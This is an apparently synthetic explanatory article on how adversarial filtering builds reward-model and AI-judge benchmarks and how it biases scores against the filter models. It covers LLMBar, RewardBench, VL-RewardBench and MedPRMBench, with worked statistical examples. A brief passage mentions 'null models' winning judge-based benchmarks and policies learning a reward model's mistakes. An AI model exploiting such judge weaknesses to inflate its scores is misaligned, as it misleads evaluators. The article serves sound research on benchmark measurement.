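# Adversarial filtering of reward model test pairs: how it works and how it biases scores

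## Reward models, preference pairs and filtering by model failure

Adversarial filtering makes a test harder. A developer runs one or more existing AI models on a large collection of test items and keeps mainly the items those models get wrong. Since about 2023, benchmark builders have applied the method to tests for reward models and AI judges, which score the output of other AI systems. The resulting benchmarks are hard, as intended, but they also depend on which models the builders used for filtering, and this can distort the scores.

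A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to output a number instead of text. The number stands for how good people would find a given answer to a given prompt. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the paper that introduced the benchmark RewardBench, describe the usual recipe. Developers show people a prompt with two answers and record which one they prefer. They then copy an existing language model, give it a final layer that yields a single score, and train it so that the preferred answer tends to score higher. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_c$, another answer $y_r$ and a scoring function $r$, it sets

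$$P(y_c \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}}.$$

The predicted probability that one response is preferred to the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a response that scores 2 points higher gets about 88%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these scores to train a second model, which can learn the reward model's mistakes.

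A judge does similar work without retraining. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a judge as a strong language model combined with a prompting method. The model receives an instruction and two answers, and picks the better one. Many judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026) shows each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and averages the results.

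The usual test item for both kinds of system is the preference pair: a prompt with two answers, one labelled better (the chosen answer) and one labelled worse (the rejected answer). A reward model scores the two answers separately and wins the pair if the chosen answer gets the higher score. A judge wins by naming the chosen answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs won, which for a reward model and $N$ pairs is

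$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[r(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r(x_i, y_{r,i})\right].$$

The bracket equals 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, so the size of the margin doesn't affect the score. Random guessing would score about 50%. A score well below that means the model tends to prefer the worse answers, which is unusual on an ordinary test but fairly common on a filtered one.

In an invented example, the prompt is "In one sentence, and without any numbers, explain why the sky is blue." The chosen answer is "Air scatters blue light more than red, so blue light reaches the eye from all over the sky." The rejected answer opens by praising the question, gives the wavelengths of blue and red light in nanometres, explains scattering over several well-organised paragraphs and finishes with a remark about sunsets. It is accurate, and it is longer, more informative and friendlier than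 the chosen answer, but it breaks both conditions in the prompt. A reward model that has learned to associate length and polish with quality will score the rejected answer higher.

Zeng and colleagues note that human readers also often lean towards the more engaging answer, so the label on such a pair has to be based on the instruction rather than on taste. Length is a poor guide to the labels on RewardBench as a whole. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a comparison of judges across public benchmarks, reports that a rule based on length alone scores 44.1% there.

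### Why builders keep the pairs that models fail

Within about two years, RewardBench lost much of its ability to tell good reward models apart. At its release in 2024, the best open model scored 89.0% and the twentieth best scored 72.1%. A table in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists eleven reward models and judges, eight of which scored between 90.2% and 93.6%. *CLM-as-a-Judge* reports 97.6% for a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B.

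Differences this small are hard to interpret. The four main sections of RewardBench hold 2,985 pairs, so one point of plain accuracy is about 30 pairs, and at 93% the sampling error of a single score is close to half a point. Most of the remaining spread is in Chat Hard, the section with trick questions and subtly wrong answers, where scores in the table of eleven models range from 76.1 to 89.7. Scores on the section of ordinary chat pairs range only from 94.1 to 98.9. A builder who wants a test that separates models will therefore want more pairs like those in Chat Hard and fewer ordinary chat pairs.

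Filtering is appealing because it can widen the gap between models' scores. Suppose two models score 92% and 94% on 1,000 pairs, and both get the same 900 pairs right. Those 900 pairs don't help tell the models apart. Without them, the models score 20% and 40% on the remaining 100, so the gap grows from 2 points to 20.

Filtering can widen the gap between two models' scores without adding any evidence. If the pairs on which the models differ stay the same, a statistical test that looks only at those pairs gives the same result. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, reports a case from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks. Exact paired tests could not separate any two adjacent submissions in the top thirty. Rescoring the submissions on only the tasks that some but not all of the top twenty had solved widened the spread of scores and swapped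 three adjacent pairs, but the tests still could not separate any of them. The wider scale is easier to read and may save money on each evaluation, but it isn't by itself more precise.

Some builders write harder material instead of filtering. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly new prompts from real users and gives most of them one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the chance level to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The Stanford AIMS Lab entry for RewardBench 2 in Stanford's measurement database lists it as not yet saturated, with 188 models scored. But on RM-Bench, another successor built to be harder, the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model averages 96.0, according to a table reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). New material takes a lot of human work and may not stay difficult for long, while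 filtering needs only existing pairs and the compute to run some models on them.

The candidate pool is the set of all pairs before filtering. A filter model is a reward model or judge whose mistakes determine which pairs stay, and several filter models that vote together form a panel. The voting rule is the threshold for dropping a pair, for instance "drop the pair if at least half of the panel gets it right". The kept set is the pairs that survive, and it becomes the benchmark. An outside model is one that took no part in the filtering.

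### From SWAG to reward model benchmarks

The name "adversarial filtering" comes from Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, a set of multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Their first concern was that people who write wrong answers have habits of style, so a model can learn to spot those answers by style alone. They therefore had a language model produce 1,023 wrong endings for each video caption, trained simple classifiers to recognise them, and repeatedly replaced the endings the classifiers caught with ones they missed. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the models of the time answered under 60% correctly.

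BERT, a language model released by Google later that year, soon passed 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that this was because the endings still gave away many of the answers. When they hid the caption and showed BERT only the endings, its accuracy fell by just 11.9 points. They built a new set with better generated endings and used BERT-Large, the bigger version of the model, as the filter. People scored 95.6% on it and BERT-Large scored 47.3%, which was still the best result of any model they tested. A filter model can therefore still rank first, presumably because it started well ahead of the others, and in that case we can learn little from its rank about how many points it lost to the filtering.

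Both of these sets changed the answers inside each question. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, instead dropped whole questions, using an algorithm called AFLite that discards those that simple classifiers get right. They did this because models had reached about 90% on variants of an older test of the same skill. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to established datasets and proposed the filtered versions as "upgraded benchmarks". On one of them, SNLI, accuracy fell from 92% to 62%.

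*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used people to find a model's mistakes. Annotators wrote examples of logical inference until the target model got one wrong or they ran out of tries, and the test sets contain only mistakes that other people confirmed. The first round's target model scored exactly zero on that round's test set, "by design". In later rounds, annotators wrote examples against a changing group of models, and such a group still scored only about 20%, compared with 33% for guessing.

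Benchmarks for judges later adopted adversarial filtering. LLMBar (Zeng and colleagues) includes pairs kept after filtering with ChatGPT-based judges. RewardBench then reused LLMBar's 319 adversarial pairs, which make up 70% of its Chat Hard section, so the section with the widest spread in scores is also largely filtered. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for judges of answers about images, went further and drew much of its set from pairs that four small models all misjudged.

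They argue for using small models because items chosen for the best current models' failures might soon be obsolete. They add that one model's failures may be peculiar to it, whereas a failure shared by several small models probably points to something hard for all models. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) gives some support to this. It sorted pairs by difficulty using three small models and found that the hard pairs were also harder for other models. But a fair comparison needs the difficulty to carry over equally to every model, and this result doesn't show that.

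### Writing, filtering and attacking

Researchers use "adversarial" for several practices, and only filtering by model failure raises the problem at issue here.

Hard pairs can also be written deliberately. For the Focus subset of *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues had a language model alter each prompt slightly, then used answers to the altered prompt as the rejected answers, so that they would be fluent but off-topic for the original. Reward models' mistakes played no part in deciding which pairs to keep. Such a set can still favor some models over others, because the answers reflect who or what wrote them, but no model scores lower for having served as the filter.

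Attacking a model also differs from filtering, which keeps the answers as they are and changes only which pairs count. An attacker looks for an input that makes a particular judge or reward model go wrong, and the input need not resemble an answer that anyone would seriously give. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that "null models", which produce the same output whatever the prompt, achieved high win rates on some benchmarks that rely on automatic judges.

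Real benchmarks combine writing hard examples with using a model's failures to select them. LLMBar's builders wrote hard pairs first and filtered them afterwards, while *Adversarial NLI*'s annotators saw the model's predictions as they wrote. Either method can bias a benchmark if a different model could have led to a different set of examples, because the set then partly reflects the model its builders used.

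Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) warned in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* that a test set designed to target one model may be unduly hard for one class of models and not for others.

Filtering can bias scores against the filter models themselves. Removing the pairs that every model gets right affects all models alike, but removing the pairs that one particular model gets right takes away that model's successes and leaves its failures. A model's own-vote penalty is the number of points it loses when it votes itself, compared with when an outside model votes in its place. Models that never voted may also lose points if they belong to the same model line as one that did, meaning that they share a base model or a developer's series. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language test, warns of a selection bias against both groups. Some builders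 leave the filter model off the leaderboard, which avoids the own-vote penalty but doesn't protect related models. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) did this with OpenAI's o3 after using it to select hard passages from French court decisions.

Filtering also biases comparisons with later models. Suppose the filter model scores 45% on the kept set and a new model, released a year later, scores 70%. The 25-point gap may overstate progress, because the builder chose the pairs based on the old model's mistakes and not the new one's. A new model that was no better on the candidate pool would still score higher on the kept set if it made its mistakes on other pairs.

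## How a filtered set of pairs is built

LLMBar is a good example because Zeng and colleagues describe its construction in detail and its pairs later reached a much wider audience through RewardBench. It has 419 pairs in two parts. The first part, called Natural, has 100 pairs, and no model voted on them. Zeng and colleagues drew instructions and answers at random from two existing preference collections, read every pair, and rewrote or discarded those in which neither answer was objectively better. One discarded pair came from an instruction to write any yes-or-no question. One answer asked whether the reader had eaten lunch and the other asked whether the reader had attended the meeting, so the label reflected only personal taste.

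The other 319 pairs form the Adversarial part. To get them, the builders made candidate pairs with a misleading rejected answer, had ChatGPT-based judges vote on them, and manually checked the pairs that were left.

### Four ways to make a misleading pair

The builders sampled instructions from Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT, three public datasets for training chat models. For each instruction, they needed a chosen answer that follows it and a rejected answer that doesn't but looks better. The chosen answer usually came from the dataset itself or from an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, a small language model. They produced the rejected answers in four ways and named each subset after the method used.

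In Neighbor, the largest subset with 134 pairs, the rejected answer is a good answer to a slightly different question. Given an instruction $x$ from a dataset $D$, the builders searched $D$ for the instruction $x'$ that is most similar to $x$ without being too similar:

$$x' = \underset{x'' \in D,\ \text{sim}(x,x'') < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \text{sim}(x, x'').$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between two instructions after an embedding model turns each into a list of numbers, and $\epsilon$ is the cut-off above which they count as too similar. The tuned LLaMA-7B then answered $x$, and its output became the chosen answer. The rejected answer was the one $D$ already contained for $x'$. It came from a stronger writer than LLaMA-7B: OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in Alpaca, people in OpenAssistant, and ChatGPT in ShareGPT. The rejected answer therefore tends to be better written, although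 it answers the wrong instruction.

In one example, $x$ asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4, and $x'$ asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube. The chosen answer is just "96" (LLaMA-7B had said 144, which was corrected after filtering). The rejected answer explains the general formula in two sentences and never gives the number. If the cut-off is too high, $x'$ may be a paraphrase of $x$, and the "rejected" answer is then correct. If it is too low, the two instructions have little in common and the mismatch is easy to spot.

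GPTInst has 92 pairs and uses GPT-4 instead of the search. GPT-4 was prompted to write a new instruction whose correct answer looks as much as possible like a correct answer to the original, but isn't one. ChatGPT then answered the new instruction. For a question about the meaning of "smaller fish to fry", GPT-4 changed "smaller" to "bigger", and ChatGPT explained the familiar idiom. ChatGPT almost always failed when it was tried as the writer of the new instructions. GPT-4 often just swapped one phrase for a related one, so these pairs are less varied than those in Neighbor.

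GPTOut, with 47 pairs, uses no second instruction. GPT-4 receives the original instruction and has to write an answer that seems right but doesn't help. Most of its attempts were either correct or obviously bad, such as an explanation of why 4/16 equals 1/4 in which the number 4 plays hide and seek in the fraction. Zeng and colleagues note that judges based on GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage on this subset, since GPT-4 wrote the rejected answers.

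The authors wrote the 46 pairs in Manual themselves, borrowing ideas from the other three subsets. One instruction asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The chosen answer says there was an independence referendum. The rejected answer is a long paragraph about the region's language, economy and independence movement, and never mentions the vote.

### The vote and the manual check

The filter consists of four judges from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback, all running on ChatGPT. Each judge compares the two answers in a pair twice, once in each order, so every pair gets eight votes. The builders drop a pair if a majority of the votes favour the chosen answer. Read literally, this rule requires at least five such votes, so a pair split four to four stays in.

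The tie matters because many judges favour answers in a particular position. A judge that always picks the first answer will be right in one order and wrong in the other. If all four judges do this, the pair gets four correct votes and survives, even though nothing in the rejected answer misled them. Showing both orders stops position from favouring either answer in the count, but it doesn't keep such pairs out of the benchmark.

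The eight votes are not independent, because all four judges use ChatGPT and can differ only in how they prompt it. A quirk of ChatGPT can therefore show up in all eight votes. ChatGPT also wrote the rejected answers in GPTInst and in the ShareGPT portion of Neighbor, so it was judging its own writing there. Other researchers have found that judges tend to favour answers from similar models. If that happened here, some pairs survived partly because ChatGPT wrote the rejected answer.

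After the vote, the authors read the surviving pairs and fixed or discarded any whose label was not objectively correct. In Neighbor, this step also catches rejected answers that happen to be right for the original instruction.

### How the pairs reached RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues reused all 419 LLMBar pairs in RewardBench. Its Chat Hard section has 456 pairs: 319 from LLMBar's Adversarial part, 100 from its Natural part, and 37 from MT Bench, an older chat test. The two answers in each of the MT Bench pairs had received similar ratings. They reformatted the LLMBar pairs for reward models, which are not affected by the order of the two answers.

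LLMBar's filter used no reward models, but the paper that introduced RewardBench used the filtered pairs to help rank more than 80 models, most of them quite unlike a prompted ChatGPT. Any peculiarities in the ChatGPT judges' mistakes in 2023 therefore became part of the standard developers used to compare reward models.

The scoring formula also gives these pairs disproportionate weight. Within Chat Hard, every pair counts equally. The overall score is a weighted average of five sections, and all have full weight except the one made up of older preference test sets, which has half weight. Chat Hard therefore contributes 1/4.5, or about 22%, of the overall score. LLMBar's adversarial pairs contribute about 15.5%, although they are 10.7% of the pairs in the four main sections. A reward model that gets ten more of them right gains 2.2 points on Chat Hard and about half a point overall. In the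 paper's table of the twenty best open models, six of the ten gaps between neighbouring models from tenth to twentieth place were half a point or less.

### Other voting rules

Builders of later reward model benchmarks have chosen quite different panels and thresholds, and one of them replaced the fixed threshold with a ranking.

Li and colleagues built the filtered part of VL-RewardBench from five existing preference datasets about images: 681 pairs from VLFeedback, 6,484 from WildVision, and all pairs from three datasets about hallucination, where a typical rejected answer describes something that isn't in the picture. Four small open models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B) each judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order, and each model's majority choice was its verdict. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if all four verdicts were wrong.

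This left 3,785 pairs. People checked them at about 65 seconds each, or some 68 hours for one pass, and kept 932. The benchmark also contains 318 pairs on mathematical and academic reasoning that did not go through the panel. Commercial models wrote the answers for those pairs, GPT-4o drafted the labels, and people reviewed them.

Like VL-RewardBench, *Agent-RewardBench* filters pairs with small models, but it compares similar pairs by difficulty instead of requiring every model to fail. Its answers are single steps in an agent's task, such as locating a button on a web page. Ten models generated the answers, and for each query the builders formed ten pairs, each combining a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. Pixtral-12B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL2-8B then judged every pair in both orders. The builders ranked the ten pairs by how accurately the three models judged them,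 then selected mostly from the middle of the ranking, with some from the hard end.

Pairs are ranked by difficulty within each query, so an easy query can still contribute its hardest pair, whereas the rule for VL-RewardBench could remove the query altogether. The builders chose mainly medium pairs because a pair that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, doesn't help rank the models.

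*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning instead of a whole answer. For each medical question, it has one correct chain and one with deliberately inserted errors, and the model under test has to mark the faulty steps. Before building any chains, Zheng, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer each question eight times and kept only the questions it got right at most four times.

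The builders also picked a Hard Subset of 700 questions from the finished test set of 6,500, using a much stricter filter that required GPT-4o-mini to fail all eight times. Each faulty step could contain only one type of error, and the errors could not change the chain's final answer. From the questions that met these conditions, the builders took the 700 with the lowest error severity scores, calculated by a formula.

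| Set | Filter models | Results per item | An item stays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Adversarial part | Four ChatGPT judges | 8 | at most 4 are right |
| VL-RewardBench, filtered part | Four small vision-language models | 12 | all four models are wrong by majority |
| *Agent-RewardBench* | Three small vision-language models | 6 | it is medium or hard among ten pairs for the same query |
| MedPRMBench, full set | GPT-4o-mini | 8 | at most 4 are right |
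| MedPRMBench, Hard Subset | GPT-4o-mini | 8 | none is right, and three other conditions hold |

A small calculation shows what kind of pair each rule selects. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of toss-ups, on which each vote has a 50% chance of being right, and traps, on which each vote has only a 20% chance. If all votes were independent, LLMBar's rule would keep 64% of the toss-ups and 99% of the traps, or about three traps for every two toss-ups. VL-RewardBench's rule would keep 6% of the toss-ups and 64% of the traps, or about ten traps for every toss-up.

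Real votes are not independent, especially when they come from the same model, so these percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for the actual benchmarks. Still, a majority rule probably lets in many pairs on which the judges were merely unsure, while a unanimous rule probably selects mostly pairs that consistently mislead them. The unanimous rule also needs a much larger pool because it discards so many pairs.

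MedPRMBench's Hard Subset has the strictest threshold of all, but its votes measure whether GPT-4o-mini could answer the medical question. GPT-4o-mini never judged the reasoning chains, which is the task the benchmark sets. A model that can't diagnose a patient could still notice that step 5 of someone else's reasoning contradicts step 2, or that it cites a blood test nobody ordered. It's also possible for a model to diagnose the patient correctly and miss these errors.

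### How much of the difficulty comes from the filter

A filtered set can be hard because its builders wrote misleading answers or because the filter removed the easy pairs. The size of the candidate pool would help to show which. Suppose 300 pairs survive a vote. If there were 400 candidates, three quarters of them fooled the judges, so the set is hard mainly because of how the answers were written. If there were 10,000, only 3% fooled the judges, and the set is hard almost entirely because the filter removed the rest.

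Zeng and colleagues give no such number for LLMBar, either in their description of the filter or in their appendix on curating the pairs, so the evidence is indirect. Selection must have mattered a lot for GPTOut, since most of GPT-4's attempts were unusable. How the answers were written seems to matter too. All four subsets went through the same kind of vote, yet an AlpacaFarm reward model that wasn't used in the vote scored 17.9% on Neighbor and 59.6% on GPTOut. Answers to a neighbouring instruction apparently mislead that reward model far more than GPT-4's attempts at unhelpful answers do. These scores don't show how much the filter contributed, because the vote may have removed very different proportions of each subset.

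VL-RewardBench offers a much cleaner comparison, because Li and colleagues also tested models on randomly sampled pairs with the same mix of tasks. Google's Gemini models scored above 95% on the random pairs, while on the benchmark Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.2% and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 57.6%. Most of that drop must be due to selection, since the filtered pairs came from existing datasets and nobody rewrote them to be harder. The human check is unlikely to explain it, because removing pairs with wrong labels should normally raise a good judge's score.

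On MedPRMBench, nine leading models scored only 1.5 points lower on average on the Hard Subset than on the full test set, and one showed no drop. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vote, because the full set already excluded the questions that were easiest for GPT-4o-mini and the three other conditions changed the mix of errors. Even so, requiring eight failures out of eight added very little difficulty. The most likely reason is that the filter model was failing at a different task from the one on the test.

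The builders also differ in how much they disclose about their pools. Zheng and colleagues give the fullest account. They started with about 226,000 questions, sent 14,982 candidates to physicians for review, and ended with 6,500 questions in the test set and 700 in the Hard Subset. The counts for VL-RewardBench are partial. Its two general-purpose datasets supplied 7,165 pairs, of which 183, or 2.6%, passed both the panel and the human check. The paper lists no starting numbers for the three hallucination datasets, which supplied the other 749 surviving pairs, so the panel's overall pass rate is unknown.

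*Agent-RewardBench* reports 1,443 entries before filtering and 1,136 after filtering by small models and human reviewers. These figures probably count queries, not pairs, and so understate how strict the filter was. With ten pairs per query, the small models would have chosen from roughly 14,000 pairs, and the filter would have kept about one in thirteen. Even a rough estimate like this is impossible for the 319 adversarial pairs in LLMBar, which carry about a sixth of the weight in RewardBench's overall score.

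## Why filtering lowers the score of the model that votes

Suppose a builder starts with 1,000 candidate pairs and filters them with one reward model, F, which gets 800 of them right. The builder discards those 800 and keeps the 200 that F got wrong. When F is then evaluated on the finished test, it gives every answer the same score as before, so it gets all 200 pairs wrong and its accuracy drops from 80% to 0%.

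A second reward model, N, was not used in the filtering. It also gets 800 of the 1,000 pairs right, and of the 200 it gets wrong, F also gets 120 wrong.

| | N right | N wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| F wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The kept set is the row where F is wrong, so F scores 0% on it. N gets 80 of those 200 pairs right and scores 40%, even though the two models tied on the pool. If the builder had filtered with N instead, N would score 0% and F would score 40%.

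Only the 160 pairs that exactly one model gets right provide evidence about which model is better. Each model gets 80 of them right. Filtering with F deletes the 80 that F gets right and keeps the 80 that N gets right. It also deletes the 720 pairs that both models get right, but this does not bias the comparison.

N can score higher than F on the kept set even if it is a worse model. A reward model that gets only 60% of the pool right will still beat F there if it gets at least one of F's 200 errors right. A better model released a year later has the same advantage on top of its real improvement.

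For any outside model N,

$$\text{N's accuracy on F's kept set} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{F and N both wrong})}{P(\text{F wrong})}.$$

Both probabilities refer to the candidate pool. The numerator is the joint error rate, here 12%, and F's error rate is 20%, so N scores 1 − 0.12/0.20 = 40% on the kept set. If the two models' errors were independent, the joint error rate would be 4%, and N would score 80% on the kept set, the same as on the pool. If N made exactly the same errors as F, it would score 0%. N's score on the kept set therefore depends on how many errors it makes and how much they overlap with F's.

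Real models' errors tend to overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantial, and higher between accurate models and between models with shared characteristics. Two models with no publicly stated connection, text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, each failed about 22% of the questions in one collection and gave the same wrong answer on nearly all of those. A builder who used one as the filter would be very wrong to assume that the filtering didn't affect the other.

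A school science test comes close to the example of F and N. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, used two simple programs as filters. One searched a large body of web text for sentences matching the question and an answer option, and the other measured how often their words occurred together. The Challenge Set contains only questions that both programs got wrong. The programs scored 1.02% and 2.03% on its test questions, above zero only because ties earned partial credit. On the remaining questions, the Easy Set, they scored 74% and 78%.

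Clark and colleagues also ran the search program with a different body of text. Over the two sets combined, the original version scored about 50% and the new version about 49%. On the Challenge Set, however, the new version scored 20.26%, 19 points more than the original, which had voted. This was still below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because some wrong answers had matching sentences in both bodies of text.

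In a more recent case, the filter and the outside model probably differ in ability as well. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes an attempt to collect legal multiple-choice questions that a model can't answer from the options alone. The filtering continued until Claude Haiku 4.5, with the question hidden, scored 20.4% on the remaining items. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items under the same conditions. Some of this 31-point gap may exist because GPT-5.6 is better at picking up clues in the options, rather than because Haiku was the filter.

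Statisticians call this kind of error circular analysis, or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes it as using the same data first to select something and then to draw conclusions about it. Li applies the term to benchmarks that score models on items chosen with those models' own outputs.

### Verdicts that change between runs

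F stays at 0% because its verdicts never change. A prompted judge's verdicts often change because language models usually generate text by random sampling.

Suppose F is a judge that still averages 80% on the pool. It always gets 700 pairs right, always gets 100 wrong, and picks at random on the other 200. In the first run it makes about 200 errors: the 100 pairs it always gets wrong and about half of the pairs it judges at random. The builder keeps only the pairs F got wrong. If F judges them again, it gets the first 100 wrong but about half of the rest right. Its score rises from 0% to about 25%, although the model, the prompt and the pairs are the same.

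This is regression to the mean. If people select cases for an extreme result that was partly luck, the next measurement will tend to be less extreme. The discarded pairs show the same effect in the opposite direction. F got all 800 of them right in the first run, but 100 of those were lucky guesses, so it would get only about 750 right in a second run. Makin and Orban de Xivry give a similar example from neuroscience. Researchers sort neurons by their activity before a treatment, and afterwards the quiet ones have become more active and the active ones quieter, which could happen even if the data were pure noise.

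If a judge gets pair $i$ right with probability $p_i$, independently in each run, its expected score when it judges the kept set again is roughly

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}.$$

The factor $1-p_i$ is the chance that the judge fails the pair in the first run, which puts the pair in the kept set. In the example, the numerator is 200 × 0.25 = 50 and the denominator is 100 + 100 = 200. For a deterministic reward model, every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, so the numerator is zero and the score stays at zero when the model is run again.

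Running the filter several times makes the kept set more stable. If the builder keeps only the pairs that F gets wrong in all three of three runs, the kept set contains the 100 constant failures and about 25 of the coin flips. F would then score about 10% in a fourth run.

Rerunning the judge removes only the part of the loss due to luck. F averages 80% on the pool and 25% on the kept set, and most of that 55-point drop comes from the 100 pairs it always fails. A different judge would always fail some other pairs and would have kept a different set.

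Real judges give stable verdicts on some pairs and unstable verdicts on others. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority for that pair. One judge never changed its verdict on 8 of the pairs, and the other never did on 10. Each judge also had 8 pairs on which it went against its majority more than 20% of the time. These rates are probably higher than on an ordinary candidate pool, because the answers were deliberately close in quality. The order of the answers also varied between trials, so some of the changes reflect position bias rather than chance.

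Judges can change their verdicts even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random sampling. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at this setting, with the model version fixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts. All of these changes came from roughly one item in eight, where the rate was about 40%. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. As a filter model, Haiku would therefore behave almost like a deterministic reward model, while Sonnet would regain part of the score it lost to filtering in a second run.

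A reward model has no sampling step, but small numerical differences between computers can still shift its scores slightly. This should only matter for pairs whose two scores are almost equal.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a large benchmark of expert-written questions, by checking each question against several leading models and rejecting any the models could answer. On the finished set, GPT-4o still scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute the scores above zero to noise in the models' answers, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The scores may also be above zero because a multiple-choice question could pass the check with some correct answers, as long as the models did worse than guessing on average, and because reviewers helped to refine the questions after the check.

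### A single vote on a panel

When a panel of models votes, a pair that one model gets right can still be kept if enough of the others get it wrong. A panel member therefore usually scores above 0% on the kept pairs. Li proves that a member's own vote still can't raise its score if the rule keeps every pair with fewer correct votes than some threshold.

The proof compares two panels that use the same candidate pool and threshold but differ in one member. The first panel includes model $m$, and the second replaces $m$ with an outside model $u$. Let $H$ be the first panel's kept set and $H'$ the second's.

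Most pairs are either kept under both panels or removed under both. If $m$ and $u$ are both right or both wrong, the vote count doesn't change. If only one is right, the outcome changes only when the other members' votes leave the pair one right vote short of removal. On a panel of four that keeps a pair when fewer than half the members are right, this happens when exactly one of the other three is right. A right vote from the fourth member then removes the pair, and a wrong vote keeps it.

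Let $e$ be the number of pairs that stay in the test only when $m$ votes. Since $m$'s vote kept them, $m$ got all of them wrong. Let $l$ be the number that stay only when $u$ votes. Since $m$'s vote would have removed them, $m$ got all of them right. Putting $m$ on the panel instead of $u$ therefore adds $e$ pairs that $m$ gets wrong and removes $l$ pairs that it gets right.

Now let $a$ be $m$'s accuracy on $H'$, the set built without its vote. It gets $a|H'|$ pairs right there, and $a|H'| - l$ pairs right on $H$. The size of $H'$ is $|H| - e + l$. The own-vote penalty is the difference between the two accuracies:

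$$a - \frac{a|H'| - l}{|H|} = \frac{e \cdot a + l\,(1-a)}{|H|}.$$

Neither $e$ nor $l$ can be negative, and $a$ lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty can't be negative either. If $m$'s vote never decides whether a pair stays, the penalty is zero.

If $a = 0.6$, $e = 20$, $l = 10$ and $|H| = 210$, then $H'$ has 200 pairs, and $m$ gets 120 of them right. When $m$ votes, the test set loses 10 pairs that $m$ gets right and gains 20 that it gets wrong, so $m$ gets 110 out of 210 right, or 52.4%. The penalty is 16/210, or 7.6 points, which is somewhat more than the average penalties of about 4 and 6.5 points that Li measured for panels of eight on two benchmarks.

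The same thing happens to $u$ when it replaces $m$ on the panel. Suppose $u$ scores 60% on $H$, or 126 out of 210 pairs. Moving to $H'$ removes the 20 pairs that $u$ got right and $m$ got wrong, and adds 10 that $u$ got wrong. Its score is now 106 out of 200, or 53%. Replacing one panel member adds or removes only 30 pairs, but it turns $u$'s lead of 60% to 52.4% into a lead for $m$ of 60% to 53%.

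The F and N example uses the same calculation with a panel of one. F is wrong and N is right on 80 pairs, so $e = 80$. F is right and N is wrong on another 80, so $l = 80$. F scores 40% on the set built with N's errors, and the formula gives (80 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.6)/200, or 40 points.

The strictest rule for a panel of several models keeps a pair only if every model is wrong, as on VL-RewardBench. Each model would then score 0% on the verdicts used for filtering, however good it was. A looser rule also limits the panel's score. LLMBar allowed at most four right verdicts out of eight, so its ChatGPT judges can't have averaged more than 50% on the kept set before the manual corrections.

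The proof doesn't cover rules that also drop the hardest pairs. Suppose a builder removes pairs that all members fail, on the grounds that they don't separate models. If every other member has failed a pair, a member's own wrong vote could then remove it, and the pair would no longer count against that member's score. *Agent-RewardBench*, which selects mainly pairs of medium difficulty, may therefore lower its filter models' scores less than a simple threshold would, or even raise them.

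### When the scored outputs did not vote

The penalty has a guaranteed direction only if the outputs that voted are also the outputs that receive the score. Otherwise $m$ may get some of the $e$ pairs right and some of the $l$ pairs wrong. Let $r_e$ and $r_l$ be the shares of those two groups that the new outputs get right, and let $a$ now be the new outputs' accuracy on $H'$. Li's general formula for the change is

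$$\frac{e\,(a - r_e) + l\,(r_l - a)}{|H|}.$$

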